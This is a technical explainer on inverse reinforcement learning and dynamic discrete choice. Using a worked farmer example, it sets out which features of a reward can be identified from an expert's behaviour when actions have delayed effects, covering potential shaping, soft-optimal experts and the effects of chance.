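# Inferring rewards from expert behaviour when actions have delayed effects: what can and cannot be identified

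## What does it mean to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent, conventionally called "the expert", may be a driver choosing roads, a physician choosing treatments or an animal looking for food. An observer sees the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took, and looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that produces a lot of reward. Econometricians work on almost the same problem as IRL under the name *dynamic discrete choice*.

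Inferring a reward is harder when actions have delayed effects, meaning consequences that arrive one or more steps later. Someone who plants a field instead of taking paid work evidently finds planting worthwhile, but an observer cannot tell from this choice alone whether they value the planting itself or the harvest some months later. Much of the theory concerns what else the observer would need to know to distinguish the two.

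### Decisions with consequences

Both fields model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

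The planting decision can be modelled as an MDP with four states: Field, Growing, Harvest and the end. In Field, the expert either takes a wage of 7.7, which ends the process, or plants. Planting leads to Growing, then to Harvest, which brings a reward of 10, and then to the end. After planting, the expert has no more decisions to make. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 the harvest, two steps away, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to an expert in Field. An expert with γ close to 1 is patient, while one with γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward.

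A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward the expert can expect in total from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s,a) is the same total for an expert who takes action a first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over the possible next states s'.

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the value of everything that follows from it. Q consists entirely of the first term for the wage, and entirely of the second for planting, which gives no reward on the day. The expert compares only the sums, so choices alone reveal little about how a sum divides between the two terms. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how good an action is compared with the state's value.

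### Two models of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer has to assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the expert always takes a best action. Then V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) in that state, a relation known as a Bellman optimality equation. A best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative advantage. Under this assumption, the expert in Field always plants.

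This model fits real records badly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that an optimal policy almost always prescribes one action per state, whereas people in the same recorded state do different things. A single season of paid work would refute the model. If the expert always plants, we can infer that planting is better than the wage, but not by how much.

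Most of the theory therefore works with a soft-optimal expert, who takes better actions more often without taking them always:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ), summing over all actions a' in the state.

This is the softmax rule. The number λ sets how noisy the choices are, and equals 1 unless stated otherwise. In Field the soft-optimal expert plants about 60 per cent of the time. The value of a state changes accordingly, from a maximum to a smoothed maximum:

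V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

This formula and the definition of Q together make up the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for λ = 1 the smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and that the equation has exactly one solution for each reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the softmax rule from an expert who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus in each state visited. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy in that state, which measures how evenly the expert spreads probability over the actions. Such an expert takes every action with positive probability. Raising λ makes the probabilities more even, and as λ shrinks to zero, the expert approaches one who always picks the best action. Adding the same constant to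 every reward, including the end state's, does not change the expert's choices.

Rearranging the softmax rule for λ = 1 gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the logarithm of a choice probability is the advantage of that choice. An observer who knows how often the expert plants knows the advantage of planting exactly. Identifiability results for soft-optimal experts start from this equation.

The entropy model just described is easy to confuse with Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, list both, along with optimality, as standard models of behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational expert also follows a softmax rule, but computes Q as if all later choices would be optimal. In the field example, the entropy and Boltzmann-rational experts behave alike because no choices remain after planting, but in longer problems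 they generally differ.

### One model in two fields

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the entropy model to IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They used the statistical principle of choosing, from all the distributions that agree with the data, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the data. Their first version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which in a random environment includes the randomness of the weather as well as that of the farmer's actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how causal entropy fixes this by conditioning at each step only on what the agent knows by then. The two methods coincide when transitions are certain, as in the field example.

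In dynamic discrete choice, the expert does not randomise. In each period, every action carries a private shock in addition to r(s,a), such as a sore back or a neighbour's offer of a tractor, which the expert sees and the observer does not. The expert takes the action with the largest sum of Q and shock. Suppose the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with mean zero and unit scale. Kang shows step by step that this expert is then equivalent to the entropy-seeking one. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, and the expected value of the largest sum is log Σ exp(Q), the smoothed maximum. The probability that a given action has the largest sum is its softmax probability. The entropy-seeking expert, who maximises expected Q plus entropy over all ways of randomising,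 arrives at the same probabilities and the same maximum. Both experts therefore satisfy the same soft Bellman equation, which has one solution, so the same reward gives them the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that with γ = 0 the model reduces to the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of one-off choices.

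Such records could not tell Kang's two experts apart, however many we had, though the explanations of their behaviour differ. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and interpret the entropy term as the expected value of the shocks that the expert gains by choosing well. They also call the assumption that shocks are independent over time restrictive, and a sore back that lasts three weeks would violate it. The equivalence mostly helps with identification, because a theorem about one expert also holds for the other, and econometricians had proved several before machine learning researchers took up the question.

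### Inverting the model

A model of the expert maps each reward to a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from the policy. The observer usually assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are known and that only the reward is unknown.

One problem is estimation, which concerns what can be learned from finite data. Cao and colleagues describe the obvious estimator, which counts the visits to a state and takes the share in which the expert chose each action. If every state can be reached from every other, a soft-optimal expert will try every action in every state repeatedly, and over a long enough record the shares converge to the true policy. In the field example the process ends, so an observer would need many separate seasons. Ten seasons might easily show four plantings or eight, while ten thousand would put the share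 of plantings very near the true 60 per cent.

The other obstacle is identification, which remains even if the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly, so more seasons of data cannot remove it. The rewards that would have produced that policy make up the *feasible reward set*. A feature of the reward is identifiable if it is the same throughout that set, up to a stated class of changes such as adding a constant. If the expert always takes a best action, the set is very large. Cao and colleagues mention the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes all actions equally good and so makes any behaviour optimal. Soft-optimal behaviour is far more informative, but they prove that it still leaves the reward undetermined, because reward can be moved between time steps in a way that leaves behaviour unchanged, which is called potential shaping.

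### Origins

The question predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria could have led to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. In 1964, Kalman asked whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control of a linear system.

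*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), the study that shaped the economic side, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. It used ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses. Replacing an engine cost about $8,000 immediately, while the benefit of fewer breakdowns came later. Zurcher replaced engines after about five years on average. Rust used the timing of replacements to infer how Zurcher judged costs to rise with mileage, including the unrecorded cost of passengers' lost goodwill. In a footnote, Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding an optimal replacement rule. Without records of breakdowns or running costs, Rust could not use Zurcher's behaviour to separate the cost of ordinary maintenance from the expected cost of a failure, and could estimate only their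 total.

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that the problem is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. They identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue, and addressed it with heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms other policies.

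### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An observer who aims to act as the expert does in the same environment can often do so without knowing the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

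An expert's past behaviour can be a poor guide to what they will do when circumstances change. If a new crop variety takes an extra season to ripen, an expert who plants for the harvest may now prefer to work for a wage, while one who enjoys planting will carry on, even if both planted equally often before. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that decision rules change when policy does, so a model built from past rules fails under a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had varied too little for anyone to extrapolate from its history. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Such forecasts depend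 on estimating the right preferences, since two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour under the new policy.

Rewards are also useful for telling a machine what to do. Skalse and Abate observe that it is hard to write down a reward that a machine cannot maximise in some unintended way, for example when a robot arm should grasp things safely or a language model should stay polite. An alternative is to learn the reward from demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This improvement shows that the learned reward produces good recommendations on roads like those in the data. It is weaker evidence that the learned reward is the travellers' own, because other rewards could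 yield the same routes.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir made this point in 2007 about eliciting preferences, and biologists have used IRL to study what animals pursue. In these cases, finding a good policy does not make up for an ambiguous reward, because the reward is what the researchers want to know.

### Three things called delay

The word "delay" covers three situations in this literature, and each causes a different problem. In the main one, an action changes the state, and the new state produces the effect later. Planting changes the state to Growing, which leads to Harvest. Installing a new engine resets the mileage, which keeps costs lower for years. An MDP can easily represent this kind of delay because the state records what the action changed. But an observer must work out how much of an action's value comes from the action itself and how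 much comes from what follows.

A delayed reward is different from a delayed effect. In chess, each move changes the board immediately, but the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This makes learning to play hard, because the player must work out which of forty moves deserve credit. It can help an observer who is inferring the reward, because knowing that all the reward comes at the end rules out most of the alternatives. The field example has both a late effect and a late reward, while Zurcher's problem had late effects but costs in every month.

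Finally, the expert or the observer may receive information late. A farmer may act on last week's soil report, or a recording system may log the planting a day late. In either case, the recorded state differs from the one the expert acted on, so counting how often each action was chosen in each recorded state estimates a policy that the expert never followed.

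## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

The set of rewards that explain an expert's behaviour is much larger if the expert always takes a best action than if the expert is soft-optimal, but both sets can be described exactly.

### An expert who always takes a best action

Suppose the expert in Field always plants, and we want every reward that would make this optimal. Growing and Harvest offer no choices and the end pays nothing, so there is only one condition. Planting, together with what follows from it, must be worth at least as much as the wage:

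r(Field, plant) + 0.9 r(Growing) + 0.81 r(Harvest) ≥ r(Field, wage).

The true reward satisfies this inequality, with 8.1 on the left and 7.7 on the right. A harvest worth 10,000 also satisfies it, as does a harvest worth nothing combined with a reward of 8 for planting itself.

Ng and Russell found the general condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for rewards that depend only on the state. Write such a reward as a column R with one entry per state. In the form given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

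(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

In the inequality, P_π is a table of transition probabilities, whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state when the expert acts as usual. I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, and its entries give the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives the value function V. P_a is the transition table for action a, so P_πV and P_aV are the expected values of the next state after the usual action and after a. The inequality must hold in every row, which means that in no state would switching to another action lead, on average, to a better next state. The immediate reward drops out because it depends only on the state and is therefore the same for every action.

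Each row gives a linear condition on R, so the set of feasible rewards is a region with flat sides. Amin and Singh also put a lower and upper limit on every entry of R, which makes the region a convex polytope. Any weighted average of two feasible rewards is therefore also feasible. Ng and Russell used a linear programme to pick one point from the region.

Some rewards in the set are useless as explanations. R = 0 always satisfies the inequality, and multiplying a feasible R by a positive number gives another solution. Cao and colleagues also describe a reward that is nonzero only for the action the expert was seen to take. If that action has the same positive reward in every state, the expert's policy is optimal whatever it is, and the behaviour is explained only by the expert wanting to do whatever the expert does.

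These degenerate rewards are still a problem for recent methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible set to several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal, but the set still contains constant rewards. A solver may return one merely because of how it breaks ties. The paper proposes penalizing rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, then selecting the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known or assumed to be much worse. Both steps add information that is not in the demonstrations. Using the penalty, for instance, means assuming that the demonstrators did not want to take the actions they never took.

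Adding a constant to every reward can also change behaviour when the process can end. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, says that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose we add 1 to every reward in the field example except the end state's. The value of taking the wage rises by 1, but the value of planting rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 because planting keeps the expert in the process for longer. A soft-optimal expert would then plant 89 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent.

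### A soft-optimal expert

Soft-optimal behaviour removes two of these ambiguities. With a reward of zero everywhere, the expert in Field would plant half the time, so a share of 60 per cent rules that reward out. Doubling all the rewards would raise the share to 69 per cent. The scale of the reward is therefore identifiable, but only if λ is known, because doubling λ along with the rewards brings the share back to 60 per cent.

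To describe the remaining ambiguity, take the equation log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which holds for λ = 1. Writing out Q and moving the reward to one side gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s').

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Every reward that explains the behaviour must have this form, with its own value function in the place of V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues adds the converse. Put any function v of the state into the formula, and the result is a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. No other reward does both. (For other values of λ, the first term becomes λ log π(a|s).)

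To prove this, we choose any v, define r by the formula, and check that v solves the soft Bellman equation for this r. The immediate reward plus the discounted v of the next state equals log π(a|s) + v(s), and its exponential is π(a|s) exp(v(s)). The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so summing over actions gives exp(v(s)). Its logarithm is v(s), so v is a solution. The equation has only one solution for each reward, so v is the value function, and the softmax rule then returns π.

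Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness step directly by considering the gap between the true value function and v. In the state where the gap is smallest, the equation implies that the gap is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The same reasoning in the state where the gap is largest shows that it cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns also shows why many rewards explain the same behaviour. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the reward has |S||A| entries. The policy gives only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state, and these are the values v(s).

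In the field example, if we assume that the end gives no reward, there are four unknown rewards and one observed number, the share of plantings. We can choose the values of Field, Growing and Harvest freely. Setting them to their true values of 8.61, 9 and 10 returns the true reward. Setting them all to zero returns r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses as a simple representative of the set. This gives planting a reward of −0.51, the wage −0.91 and the harvest zero. It reproduces the 60 per cent share of plantings exactly, but it is not a plausible account of what a farmer wants.

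*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for an expert who always acts optimally. Again we may choose any function of the state as the value function. This fixes the rewards of the best actions, while the reward of every other action can be anything low enough to keep that action inferior. The expert's behaviour therefore leaves undetermined both the value of each state and how far each rejected action falls short of the best one. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes the inferior actions too, and the observer can infer the size of each shortfall from how often this happens.

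*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the corresponding result for an expert with a fixed number of steps T, when both policy and reward may change from step to step. Every state then has a free value at every step, and only the value after the last step must be zero, which gives T|S| free numbers instead of |S|.

The theorem also affects estimation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that moving between rewards in the set shifts the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the likelihood of the data does not change. Maximising the likelihood therefore cannot single out one reward from the set. If an algorithm returns a single reward, something other than the data has determined the choice, perhaps a normalisation or the search's starting point.

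### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already met this freedom while working on the design of rewards. Engineers often add extra rewards to help a machine learn, and sometimes the machine then learns the wrong behaviour. Ng and his co-authors traced some well-known cases to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. The safe form uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

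γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s'.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show why these extra rewards do not change which behaviour is best by adding them up along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do those for every later state except the last, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The expert did not choose the starting state, so this total is the same for every course of action. Jenner et al. compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its endpoints.

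Potential shaping and Theorem 1 describe the same set of rewards. If two rewards from the theorem's formula have value functions v and w, the second equals the first plus γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ = v − w. So when rewards have the form r(s,a), the feasible reward set of a soft-optimal expert consists of the true reward and all its potential shapings. In the field example, shaping the true reward with Φ equal to the true value function gives the log-policy reward. This lowers both options in Field by 8.61, from 8.1 and 7.7 to −0.51 and −0.91.

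### Equivalent here, or equivalent everywhere

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, and that the only other change with this guarantee is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping is still the only addition to the reward with this guarantee when the observer knows that certain transitions are impossible. They assume only that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

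For an observer of a single environment, two rewards need only lead to the same behaviour under that environment's actual transition probabilities. If the expert always acts optimally, many changes to the reward besides shaping meet this condition. In Field, for example, we could cut the wage from 7.7 to 2 and the expert would still plant.

For a soft-optimal expert, shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same. But a shaped reward written as r(s,a) includes an average of Φ over the next states, which depends on the transition probabilities, so the reward can predict the wrong behaviour when those probabilities change. Suppose hail starts to destroy half of all plantings on the first day, so that planting leads to Growing or to the end with equal probability. Under the true reward, planting is now worth 4.05 against a wage of 7.7, and the expert plants about 2.5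 per cent of the time. The log-policy reward is still −0.51 for planting and −0.91 for the wage, so it predicts that the expert plants 60 per cent of the time.

A reward defined on transitions would have got this right. Shaping with the same potential gives −0.51 for a planting that survives and −8.61 for one lost to hail. Planting is then worth −4.56 on average, which is 3.65 below the wage, the same gap as under the true reward. But the old records contain no hail, so the observer could not have learned the −8.61 from them.

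Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that remains across all environments from ambiguity that comes from observing behaviour in only one. They call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Ambiguity between equivalent rewards is *representational*. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states differ only in units and in a constant payment that the agent receives whatever it does. Amin and Singh see no point in telling such rewards apart, so they pick one from each equivalence class by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Any other ambiguity is *experimental*. It comes from the limits of the environment in which the agent was observed, and observing the agent in suitable further environments can remove it.

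Amin and Singh class potential shaping as an experimental ambiguity, meaning one that can be removed by observing the expert in more environments. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Amin and Singh allow rewards to depend only on the state, whereas a shaping term generally depends on the next state as well. They also let the discount factor vary between environments, and a shaping term built with γ = 0.9 does not cancel for an expert whose γ is 0.5. Under these assumptions, two rewards are equivalent only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

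The zero reward does not fit neatly into either category. Amin and Singh assume that experts always act optimally, and any behaviour is optimal for an expert with zero reward, including behaviour identical to that of an expert with definite preferences. An algorithm that always recognised the zero reward would therefore sometimes misjudge an expert who has preferences, even after any number of experiments. For this reason, Amin and Singh require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. This exception is unnecessary for soft-optimal experts, because one with no preferences would choose every action with equal probability.

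### Which ambiguities matter?

An ambiguous reward may still be good enough for its purpose. To test this, Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that maps each reward to what an observer would see with unlimited data. Rewards with the same value of f form a group that the data cannot tell apart. They treat the intended use as another function, g, that maps each reward to the result someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g. Much of their paper works out the groups for different kinds of data and different uses.

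For a soft-optimal expert in a fixed environment, all the rewards in a group are potential shapings of one another, so they share the same optimal policies. An observer who only wants a good policy for this environment can therefore use any of them. The groups have the same structure for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who plans as if all later choices will be optimal. However, the same data cannot show whether the farmer values the harvest, because the harvest has value under only some of the rewards in the group.

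The test also fails for predictions about new environments. When rewards may depend on the next state, the reward for one possible outcome of an action can be raised and the reward for another lowered so that the average, and hence the behaviour, stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that this alone can make a learned reward arbitrary wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Most work on this subject avoids this problem by using rewards of the form r(s,a), which don't depend on the next state. But shaping can still make the predictions wrong, as the hail example shows.

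Whether shaping matters can also depend on the potential of the starting state. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies planning for the worst case in a set of candidate rewards, and keeps only one representative of each shaping class, treating the rest as redundant. This is right for any single reward, but finding the worst case means comparing totals under different rewards, and shaping lowers every total by the potential of the starting state. The representatives are safe to compare if that potential is zero.

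How ambiguous the reward is depends on the kind of data. We could repeatedly ask the farmer to choose between two fragments of experience, such as a day's planting with nothing after it and a harvest with nothing before it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the farmer's answers have softmax noise, comparisons between all possible fragments determine the whole reward, except for transitions that can never happen. Potential shaping no longer leaves the reward ambiguous, because the fragments start and stop in different places and the potentials do not cancel. Without noise, the comparisons would show only which fragment is better, not by how much. Behavioural records contain no such comparisons, because a farmer who plants also gets the harvest.

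### States the expert never visits

Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, but records cover only the states that the expert reached. A soft-optimal expert takes every available action now and then, so over a long enough record they reach every state accessible from where they started. The rewards in inaccessible states could be anything. Skalse and colleagues list this as a separate ambiguity from potential shaping.

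An expert who always acts optimally leaves larger gaps in the record, because they also avoid states they could have reached. If the wage in Field were 9, such an expert would always take it, and no record would contain a harvest. The observer could still infer that a harvest is worth at most 9/0.81, or about 11.1, assuming that planting and growing bring no reward of their own, because the expert would have planted if a harvest were worth more. Amin and Singh handle these cases by accepting a reward if at least one of its optimal policies matches the recorded actions in the states the expert visited.

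"Never visited" needs a more careful definition when states form a continuum. If the state includes the exact moisture of the soil, the expert has zero probability of meeting any particular value, though some value always occurs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to such spaces for soft-optimal experts with a fixed number of steps. It proves that adding a function h to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when h is the sum of a potential shaping and a function that is zero along the expert's trajectories with probability 1. The second function can take any bounded values on sets of states and actions that the expert has zero probability of entering. These sets are the same for all soft-optimal experts in the same environment, so the observer can identify them without knowing the true reward.

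Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how to calculate which weights the data cannot distinguish when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature's advantage is how much more of that feature an action brings, now and later, than the expert's average behaviour in that state. A change in the weights is undetectable exactly when the feature advantages, each multiplied by the change in its weight, sum to zero along the expert's trajectories. In the field example, where the wage is known and planting and harvest have one weight each, planting brings 1 unit of the planting feature and 0.81 discounted units of the harvest feature. The record therefore determines the planting weight plus 0.81 times the harvest weight, but not either weight separately.

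## How do delayed effects hide where the reward lies?

When an action has a delayed effect, an observer can mistakenly attribute the effect's reward to the action, or the action's reward to the effect, and still predict everything the expert does. The field example is small enough to show this in full.

### Two explanations of the same planting

Harvest is worth 10 and Growing, one step earlier, is worth 9, so planting is worth 8.1, against a wage of 7.7. A soft-optimal expert therefore plants with probability

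exp(8.1) / (exp(8.1) + exp(7.7)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.599.

Only the gap of 0.4 between the two options affects the result. We can apply potential shaping with Φ(Growing) = 9, Φ(Harvest) = 10, and Φ = 0 for Field and the end.

| | Original reward | Change, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 7.7 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 7.7 |
| Planting | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Growing | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
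| Harvest | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Under the new reward, the farmer enjoys planting and does not care about the crop. The options in Field are still worth 8.1 and 7.7, so this farmer also plants with probability 0.599. Both rewards are believable descriptions of a person, unlike the log-policy reward in the previous section.

If planting brings a reward of x and the harvest a reward of h, every farmer with x + 0.81h = 8.1 behaves the same way. One such farmer hates planting (x = −8.1) but values the harvest highly (h = 20).

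### A longer season

The explanations predict different behaviour when the delay changes. Suppose a new variety needs an extra, unrewarded step between Growing and Harvest. A farmer who plants for a harvest worth 10 now values planting at 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is less than the wage, and plants with probability 0.399. A farmer who enjoys planting still values it at 8.1 and plants with probability 0.599. The farmer who detests planting loses the most from the wait and plants with probability 0.23.

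Planting is now worth x + 0.729h, which equals 8.1 − 0.081h for every pair (x, h) that fits the old record. An observer who was sure that h lay between 0 and 10 could predict only that the share of plantings would be between 40 and 60 per cent.

Placing the reward on the intermediate state gives a stranger prediction. Shaping with Φ(Harvest) = 10 alone moves the whole reward to Growing, where it becomes 9, and this also fits the old record. If the new variety simply spends two steps in Growing, the farmer receives a reward that depends only on the state and action twice, so planting is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 9 = 15.39. The observer would predict that the longer wait makes the farmer plant more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

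### What whole seasons reveal

Behaviour does fix something about the reward, and for an environment without chance we can say exactly what. When each action has a certain result, the advantage equation for λ = 1 reads

log π(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Multiply this by γᵗ and add it up over a trajectory, and the intermediate values cancel just as the potentials do in shaping. The value of the last state also drops out if the process has ended there, or if the trajectory is so long that discounting makes it negligible. What remains is

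Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀).

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this identity for any sequence of actions, including ones the agent would rarely take. They used it to train agents with known rewards by adjusting estimates of the policy and the values until the two sides agreed. In IRL, the observer knows the left side, and the right side contains the unknown reward.

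The original field example has only one decision, so we add a second to illustrate the identity. The farmer in Growing can now sell the young crop for 8.5 and end the process, or wait for the harvest. The farmer waits with probability 0.622. The option to sell makes Growing more valuable, so the farmer plants with probability 0.696, and V(Field) rises to 8.89. For planting and waiting, the discounted log-probabilities sum to −0.363 + 0.9 × (−0.474) = −0.79, which is the return of 8.1 minus 8.89. Planting and selling gives −1.24, or 7.65 minus 8.89, and taking the wage gives −1.19, or 7.7 minus 8.89.

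V(s₀) is the same for every season that starts in Field, so it cancels when we subtract one season's return from another's. The observer can therefore recover every difference in return between whole seasons. The observer cannot recover how each return divides among its steps, because shaping changes all the returns from one starting state by the same amount.

This ambiguity would remain even if the farmer told us the exact return of every season. Skalse and colleagues prove that the returns of whole trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping with a potential that is zero at the start. In the original example, we could learn that the return is 8.1 for planting and 7.7 for the wage and still not know whether the farmer likes planting.

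We can use the identity to compare seasons only if they start in the same state. If some seasons start in Field and others in an orchard, the unknown V(s₀) differs between them. The farmer's behaviour then doesn't show whether a good year in the orchard is better than a good year in the field, so we would have to ask the farmer.

Some algorithms implicitly fix how reward is divided among steps. Cao and colleagues observe that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL treats each action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This assumes a constant value function, and hence an expert who ignores the future. In the farmer's case, this assumption attributes all the value of planting to an immediate reward for planting.

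### When chance intervenes

Return to the hail that destroys half of all plantings, and suppose that it has always done so. The farmer then plants about 2.5 per cent of the time, and V(Field) is 7.73. A planting that survives has a return of 8.1, and one lost to hail has a return of 0. But the farmer made the same choice in both seasons, so both have the same log-probability, −3.68. The identity needs another term:

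Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀) − Σ γᵗ⁺¹ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]).

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each new state turned out than the farmer could expect when choosing the action. It is +4.05 when the crop survives and −4.05 when hail destroys it. Subtracting it gives the correct total in both cases, because 8.1 − 7.73 − 4.05 and 0 − 7.73 + 4.05 both equal −3.68. Luck averages to zero, so the original identity still holds on average. Nachum and colleagues prove this for any fixed sequence of actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the corresponding decomposition for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They also note that luck may not average out in a finite record.

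Because of chance, the observer can infer from behaviour the differences in expected return between courses of action, but not the differences between individual seasons.

Ignoring the luck term can badly distort the inferred reward. Maximum-entropy IRL often starts from a formula in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that this formula holds only in deterministic environments. A common variant for random environments multiplies the exponential by the transition probabilities. With hail, the true reward and the usual discounting, this variant predicts planting in 43 per cent of seasons instead of 2.5 per cent, because it gives extra weight to seasons with good weather, as if the farmer could choose the weather. An observer who fitted the variant to the farmer's actual behaviour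 would conclude that the harvest was worth about 5.8, because so few plantings would suggest little interest in the crop.

### Features that always come together

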